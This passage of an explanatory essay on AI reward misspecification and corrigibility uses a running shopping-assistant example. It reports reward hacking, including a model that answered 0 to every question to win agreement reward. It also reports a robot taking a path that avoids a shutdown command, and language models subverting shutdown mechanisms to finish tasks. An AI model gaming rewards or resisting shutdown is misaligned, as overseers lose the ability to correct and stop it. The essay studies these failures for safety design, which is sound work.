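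More varied input can expose such a hypothesis when people guide a robot arm along different paths, but Ana chooses in one shop, where price and speed always relate to noise in the same way. It is also still hard to tell a bad list of rewards from a bad model of the person, and this problem extends well beyond the robot experiments.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this policy, π, into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The pair is compatible with the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

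Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour rules out no reward. They add a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does next, its regret under some reward that is still possible is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

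Results like this usually go away if the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that here they don't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three empty explanations of Ana are then about as simple as any explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of what she does:

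- she wants nothing, and just behaves this way;
- she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational;
- she wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and always picks her worst option.

The explanation a person would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for something. A full account would have to state the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture with qualitative support.

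They do prove that an explanation and its exact reverse are about equally complex. If "Ana wants quiet and gets it 95% of the time" fits, so does "Ana wants noise and gets quiet by mistake 95% of the time". The reversal flips the signs of both the reward and β in the Boltzmann formula, which leaves every probability unchanged. Observing Ana in a new shop can therefore rule out "wants slow" but can't distinguish these two explanations, whichever shop it is.

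The true reward is among the candidates here, but the observer can't identify it. A designer therefore can't solve the problem of missing rewards by allowing every reward together with every kind of irrationality.

One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, though what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. They also give a more useful reply. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

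Designers already make such assumptions. Requiring β to be at least zero rules out the woman who wants noise and keeps failing to get it. The theorem is therefore little threat to an assistant that assumes Boltzmann choice, but it does limit how flexible a designer can make the model of the person. Skalse credits Shah and colleagues with pioneering models of behaviour learned from data in 2019. He expects such models to be more accurate than hand-written ones, but doubts that any will ever be free of misspecification.

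### Several models that agree

In RLHF, some developers train an ensemble of reward models, or have several language models judge the same answers, and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches errors that the models make separately, but it can miss errors they share. Suppose ten copies of the original shopping assistant, with β fixed at 1, each watch a different set of fifty of Ana's choices. About three times in four, all ten will favour "wants slow".

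Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Leaving out constants that don't affect which answer wins, judge *j* gives answer *a* a score equal to its true quality plus that judge's error. For any function *h* that averages zero over the answers,

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a) = \big[q(a) + h(a)\big] + \big[e_j(a) - h(a)\big]$$

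The same scores can result from different combinations of true quality and an error shared by all the judges. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove the shared error, and their disagreement measures only the errors they don't share. Finding the shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a verified answer.

Shared errors also reduce what each extra judge adds. If *J* judges are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is as accurate as the mean from *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges were equally noisy, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 1.8 independent ones. Both equivalents may really be somewhat higher, because the audit measured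 errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error that all the others share.

Ensembles still help. In another audit, five judges chose among 32 attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Together they picked a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They still picked a correct attempt for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one. The model that wrote the attempts was very weak, so the results may not hold for better models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a substitute reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average. It uses this to explain why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what people want.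 Averaging can bring the substitute closer to the true reward only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that shared errors survive in ensembles of reward models, and newer experiments show the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

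Training can even produce agreement on a wrong answer. In an experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model earned reward when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own answers to that question. It learned to answer 0 to every question. In one case it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

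*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simulated tasks. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most an increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement. That may be reasonable when errors come from sparse or noisy data. It fails for the ten shopping assistants, which can agree completely about a machine that would cost Ana 50.

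### What a self-test is worth to the assistant

An assistant that controls its own time must also decide whether to test itself. A strict Bayesian assistant has no reason to, because it is certain that one of the rewards on its list is right.

An ideal reasoner learns nothing from a test on choices it has already seen, because the result depends only on those choices and its belief already accounts for them. If the assistant's designers make it suspend purchases after an alarm, the test looks harmful to the assistant. With β fixed at 1, the assistant values the industrial machine at almost +10 after fifty choices. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it expects the test to reduce reward by 0.5 with no offsetting benefit, because it believes every alarm is false. If the test really had a 50% chance of catching the fault, it would be worth 25 to Ana.

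New data, such as choices from another shop, can help the assistant, but only to decide between "wants slow" and "wants cheap". Both new data and questions become less valuable to the assistant as it grows more confident.

The assistant also expects to be well calibrated, which means, for example, that events it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that every coherent Bayesian expects this, and thought the result had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. Oakes (1985) explains that the forecaster's own prior gives calibration probability one, and shows that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence of events. A forecaster with a bad prior is therefore as sure of its calibration as one with a good prior.

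Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that the result always holds when the forecaster learns how earlier events turned out, but otherwise requires further conditions. The assistant that fits β learns what Ana chooses, and its predictions of her choices are perfectly calibrated (it predicts 68% and observes 68%). It never learns whether she wanted slow appliances, so it can't check its 99.99% on that question in the same way. Its errors about different purchases also can't cancel out, because they all depend on the same reward.

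In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that this self-assurance counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He describes an agent that sees an endless string of binary digits one at a time and has to judge whether the string encodes a rational number. Agents that are open-minded in a certain sense fail to converge on the truth for typical strings (all but a negligibly small set, in a topological sense), yet they assign probability zero to failing.

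A simpler case of Belot's is closer to Ana's assistant. Someone who starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads is right about only one kind of coin, yet gives zero probability to being wrong. Bayesians can admit some limits. If they know neither a coin's bias nor whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter, they grant that tosses won't reveal which of the three it is. But they can admit this only because all three are among the possibilities they consider.

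*Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) answers that a Bayesian may doubt its own convergence if it gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong et al.) replies that the supposedly modest beliefs this permits can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. This hardly helps an assistant, because admitting in advance that it may become certain of a falsehood doesn't stop it from acting on that falsehood later.

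A more ordinary kind of doubt does more. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of ε to having the wrong list, in a way that would make the industrial machine cost Ana 50. Let *w* be the test's chance of detecting this, and let α be its false alarm rate. While the assistant would otherwise buy the machine, the test is worth running if

$$50\,\varepsilon\, w > 10\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha$$

With *w* at 50% and α at 5%, this holds for any ε above about 2%. The argument against self-testing therefore fails unless the assistant is nearly certain about its list.

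But doubt doesn't make a test any better at detecting the error. In the original shop with a fitted β, *w* is no higher than α, and the condition becomes ε > 1/6. At that level of doubt, the assistant already expects to lose by buying the machine, so it shouldn't buy it whatever the test result. The test is therefore not worth running at any level of doubt. Doubt can still keep the assistant from buying a machine unlike any that Ana has chosen, but it would need evidence from outside its own records to find out whether the doubt was justified.

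## Designs that expect the true reward to be missing

Ana can supply the outside evidence herself if the assistant has a way to take it in. An assistant that merely ignores what it can't explain has no way to do that, so it will need the same correction the next day.

### Teaching a new feature

A robot can ask for help when it is uncertain about an input. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot named the feature it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations that would clarify it. It named the feature by filling in a fixed sentence template, with "human" in one task and "laptop" in another. A robot that has no feature for noise could not use this template to ask about noise.

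*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) lets a person teach the robot a feature it lacks. When the β estimated from a correction falls below a threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot to keep a mug away from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

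A neural network then learns a function φ that gives each state of the arm and its surroundings a number between 0 and 1. It treats any two states on a trace as a comparison, in which the earlier state *s* probably has more of the feature than the later state *s′*:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a feature instead of a reward, and it allows for noise in the traces. Training also pushes the feature toward one value at the start of every trace and toward another at the end. A trace of 100 states contains 4,950 pairs, so ten traces provide almost 50,000 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its reward with an initial weight of zero, then learns from the correction it couldn't explain before.

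Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a seven-joint robot arm, using up to 20 traces for most features and up to 40 for the two hardest. They report that their method needed less human input than learning a reward directly from demonstrations, and that its rewards generalized better. They found this both with the physical arm and in a user study in simulation.

The person can teach only functions of what the robot already measures. In these experiments the robot measured the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand, none of which would reveal noise. Positions and orientations were so correlated that training on both together was difficult, so Bobu and colleagues trained on one or the other. The robot also asks only after an alarm, and in Ana's original shop the alarm usually doesn't go off. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022)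 adds a version that needs no alarm because the person teaches each feature before she teaches the reward, but she then has to think of all the features in advance.

Feature traces can also lead a model to learn the wrong feature, because moving the arm away from one object changes its distance from others. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a harmless cup next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. After training on traces in which only the arm moved, all four of their models learned to avoid the original location of the laptop and cup rather than the laptop itself.

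They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. One model, which starts from hand-built descriptions of where each object is relative to the arm, now learned roughly the right feature. Two others marked too wide an area, and the fourth still didn't connect the feature with the laptop. Moving the laptop helps because it breaks a correlation that had hidden the real cause, as a second shop would for Ana's assistant. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would make such helpful edits.

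Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, study an agent that can add new concepts. In their example, the agent grows barley and has learned which seed and fertiliser work best, but one year many of its crops are deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent adds the fungus to its model of the world and to its reward, and adds spraying to its possible actions. In simulations of randomly generated problems, such agents converged on the best policy even when they started unaware of factors critical to it.

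The conditions are favourable. The adviser knows the whole problem and is always sincere, competent and relevant, and the agent can observe any factor once it has heard of it. The agent also receives a reward after each decision, so it can tell when a harvest is bad, whereas Ana's assistant sees only what she does.

Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent can't observe a new factor in old cases. Likewise, Ana's first fifty choices would have no noise readings. But once someone had mentioned noise, new evidence would accumulate quickly. Suppose the designers gave the assistant a noise meter and added "wants quiet" at even odds with "wants slow", with the same reward gap of 1. The two rewards disagree in 30% of pairs, and Ana takes the quieter appliance in 95% of those. "Wants quiet" would gain 0.27 nats per choice and typically reach 99 to 1 after about 17 choices.

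### A hypothesis for "none of these"

Designers who can't name the missing reward can still allow for it by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which holds that none of the listed rewards is right. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, so they must decide what the catch-all predicts. The obvious neutral choice is to treat Ana's decisions as coin tosses.

Suppose they give this catch-all a probability of 2% and split the rest evenly between "wants slow" and "wants cheap", with β fixed at 1. In the original shop, coin tosses have a divergence of 0.066 nats from Ana's behaviour, compared with 0.006 for "wants slow". The catch-all therefore loses about 0.06 nats per choice relative to "wants slow", and its probability shrinks towards zero, like that of any other hypothesis that fits worse than the best one.

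The designers also have to decide what the industrial washing machine would be worth if the catch-all were true. If they assume a loss of 50, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the catch-all justifies asking Ana while its probability is above 0.2%. The probability typically falls to that level after about 50 choices. An assistant without the catch-all stops asking after 26, so including it extends the questioning by about 24 choices. After 100 choices, the catch-all's probability is about 0.01%.

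This catch-all does better in the shop where slow appliances are mostly loud, gaining 0.12 nats per choice on "wants cheap" and typically overtaking it after about 27 choices. So it detects the same kind of wrong reward that an assistant detects by inferring β.

In the original shop, designers could keep the assistant in doubt by setting a floor below which no evidence can push the probability of the catch-all. Any floor above 0.2% keeps the assistant asking about every purchase that it thinks could lose Ana 50. She loses 0.1 each time it asks, and it never stops asking. This is worthwhile if more than one such purchase in 500 would really lose her 50, but the designers have to guess both that rate and the size of the loss. If they had assumed a loss of 5, the floor would have to be above 2% to keep the assistant asking.

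The floor also improves what the assistant learns from a refusal. Suppose that after fifty choices the catch-all has a probability of 0.2%, and "wants cheap" has its typical 0.012%. If the assistant treats Ana's answers as truthful, a refusal raises the catch-all to about 94%. The assistant then concludes that it doesn't know what she wants, whereas without the floor it would have become certain that she wanted cheap appliances. If it assumes that 5% of her vetoes are slips, two vetoes stop the purchase instead of four, because even a moderate probability of losing 50 outweighs a probable gain of 10.

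A more flexible catch-all might not need a floor. It could estimate how often Ana takes the slower appliance, starting from a uniform belief about the rate, without attributing any reward to her. Its probability typically falls from 2% to about 1% after 80 choices. It then rises, because its estimate approaches the real rate of 68% while "wants slow" still predicts 73%, and it overtakes "wants slow" after roughly 1,000 choices. But if the assistant also infers β, the prediction of "wants slow" moves to 68% too. The two then fit equally well, so Ana's behaviour can neither remove the doubt nor confirm it, and the doubt settles at a level that depends on the designers' priors.

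### Giving each choice less weight

A different remedy slows all learning down. Grünwald and van Ommen raise each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)^{\eta}$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the belief stays at the prior. Values in between give the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does. At η = 0.4, "wants slow" gains 0.072 nats per choice instead of 0.18. Its typical odds after fifty choices are 37 to 1 instead of 8,100 to 1, and the assistant stops asking after about 64 choices.

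Vetoes are also evidence, so tempering weakens them in the same proportion. At a 5% slip rate, a veto normally divides the odds by 19, but at η = 0.4 it divides them by only 3.2. After fifty choices, Ana still needs four vetoes to stop the industrial machine, as she would without tempering. Designers could exempt vetoes from tempering, but they would then be relying on a judgement about which evidence to trust rather than on the slower learning rate itself.

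The best η depends on how the data arise, which nobody knows in advance. Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm, SafeBayes, that learns η from the data. In their curve-fitting problem, where ordinary updating drifted toward complicated and inaccurate curves, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and performed very well. It was also competitive with ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. Using Bayes' rule to infer η as one more unknown did not work nearly as well, because it produced values that were too high.

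SafeBayes selects a small learning rate η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so it works well for a belief that keeps shifting among bad hypotheses. The belief of Ana's assistant concentrates quickly on "wants slow", so SafeBayes would probably leave η near 1. And a reward for quiet that starts with zero probability stays at zero at any learning rate.

### Planning for the worst reward

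An assistant can also keep its beliefs and change how it acts on them. For the robot that had never seen lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample *W* of possible reward weights from its belief, and choose the route ξ that does best under whichever sampled weights are worst for it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w \in W}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

where φ(ξ) gives the features of the route. They also tried finding the worst weights separately for each step. This was considerably more robust, because the sample then needs to contain only one set of weights that penalizes each kind of terrain. When they judged the whole route at once, a single set had to penalize every dangerous terrain together.

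Suppose Ana's assistant plans this way with both of its rewards in *W*. Compared with keeping the old machine, buying the industrial one is worth +10 under "wants slow" and −10 under "wants cheap". The worst case is −10, so the assistant doesn't buy it, even at odds of 8,100 to 1 in favor of "wants slow". Ana keeps her 50, although neither reward involves noise.

This protection is fragile. If the assistant draws *W* from its posterior after fifty choices, a sample of 100 rewards has only about a 1.2% chance of including "wants cheap". Without it, the worst case in the sample is +10, and the assistant buys. The method worked for lava because the robot was still very uncertain about lava, so its samples varied. The method also doesn't help when the machine is on sale, because buying it then scores well under both rewards.

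The assistant's decision also depends on the reference point. It refused the machine because its designers measured every option against keeping the old one. If they had measured against buying instead, buying would have scored 0 and keeping the old machine would have scored −10 in its worst case, so the same assistant with the same beliefs would have bought. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average features of the robot's behaviour in training. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary. For an assistant about to do something new, leaving things as they are seems a safer reference point, but only where doing nothing is harmless.

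Pessimism also makes the assistant miss good opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect robots will need to use their remaining uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. This would let them take some of the opportunities they would otherwise miss, provided they are still uncertain about the reward.

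### Obedience that doesn't depend on the reward

In all of these designs, the assistant still uses its estimate of Ana's reward to decide whether to listen to her. The hard-coded shutdown command in Carey's games doesn't depend on that estimate. He recommends building the command as a small, simple module, which is much easier to verify than a complete theory of what a person might want.

The module doesn't help if the robot can get around it. In another of Carey's games, the robot can take a path on which it never receives the command, and the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because then it shuts down even when it has the right reward, and the person gains nothing. Designers could instead give it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. It then accepts the switch if avoiding it would reduce its total reward even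 slightly, but avoids it if that would bring any gain, for example from reusing the switch's parts.

Carey therefore asks for a robot that the module can override, and that has some small incentive to keep the module and none to remove or ignore it. He thinks such a design is feasible within assistance games but doesn't provide one. He also shows why the module must not rely on the robot's own categories. If a robot treats two different actions as the same, it can predict a person's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action every time. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot can ignore that order permanently while its own tests detect no error.

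*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at a task can outweigh disobeying one. The robot then prefers to be on or off depending on what the person has just told it. This priority has to be part of how the system chooses, because a written instruction may not have the same force. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and other language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, whose instructions are supposed to take priority.

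### Five separate terms

Nayebi gets a similar priority from ordinary numbers. His assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$$

In order, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task term can't exceed some bound *B* in either direction. One condition on the weights is

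$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

An assistant that acts without approval lowers *U*₁ from +1 to −1 and so loses 2α₁. The condition makes this loss larger than anything it could gain from the truth, impact and task terms combined. The opinion Ana's assistant has of the machine affects only *U*₅, so even if it were 99.99% sure of "wants slow", it would wait for her approval, and her first veto would stop the purchase.

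Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It pursues the task only within those limits. This holds whatever the person and the assistant can each observe, even if the person makes mistakes. If the assistant has learned the terms imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to these errors.

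His theorem for repeated decisions applies only when γ, the factor by which the assistant discounts each later round, is below 1/9, so that the next round counts less than a ninth as much as the present one. This limit follows from the theorem's requirement that each of three safety margins exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of the weights. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum is always larger than 4α₄, so γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means that γ is below 1/9. Under that condition, the bound on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each additional round. These limits may be acceptable for an assistant that handles purchases one at a time, but the theorem offers little assurance about long projects.

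Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result either, and Nayebi proves that neither implies the other. To show that the person benefits, he assumes that shutdown is at least harmless on average and that she is vigilant, meaning she switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown given what she knows. Ana is vigilant if she can hear the machine. But if she sees only a catalogue without noise ratings, she might approve the purchase, and an assistant that waited for her approval would still leave her 50 worse off. The truthfulness term doesn't help, because the assistant can't tell her about something it doesn't record.

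Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite the agent. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. It is feasible, however, to check whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

Nayebi's design can still be misspecified, but Ana can stop the assistant even if her true reward isn't on the list. What matters most now is that designers accurately measure whether the assistant waited, whether the switch works and whether a statement is true. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by checking facts against retrieved documents. He acknowledges that the truthfulness and impact measures work for chat-length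 interactions but will need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. These properties are still easier to specify than everything a person might care about.

### What constant deference costs

An assistant that must wait for approval before every action is not very useful. Carey raises this objection to his own proposed fix. If a robot is exactly indifferent to shutdown and lets the person break ties, it ends up deferring to her whenever shutdown is possible, which undermines the reason for giving it autonomy. The same objection applies to Nayebi's assistant, which must wait every time. At 0.1 per approval, 500 routine purchases would cost Ana as much as one industrial machine.

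One reply is that obeying a command disrupts the robot's work much less than waiting for one. Carey's module does nothing until the person uses it, so the robot can work without interruption, as long as she notices problems in time.

Designers could also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or unlike anything the person has chosen before. Buying an industrial machine for ten flats would meet both conditions, even without a noise reading, while replacing a kettle would meet neither. This would remove most of the burden of approvals. It would miss a purchase that differs from earlier ones only in features the assistant doesn't record, though a mistake over one kettle would be small.

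A person can also sometimes steer a robot without slowing it down. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot assumes the person is simply building, and is initially more than two-thirds sure she wants the second shape, it will complete that shape whatever she does. Even if she puts her block at the side, the robot puts its own on top, because a block at the side is a sensible move for either shape.

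If the robot reads her move as a deliberate signal, it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and a block on top to mean the second. She can then get either shape whatever the robot believes at the start, as long as it gives both some probability, and she loses nothing by signalling because each signal is also a correct move. The paper proves that this works in any game where every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without making a worse move. If she wants a third shape, though, she has no move that would communicate this to the robot.
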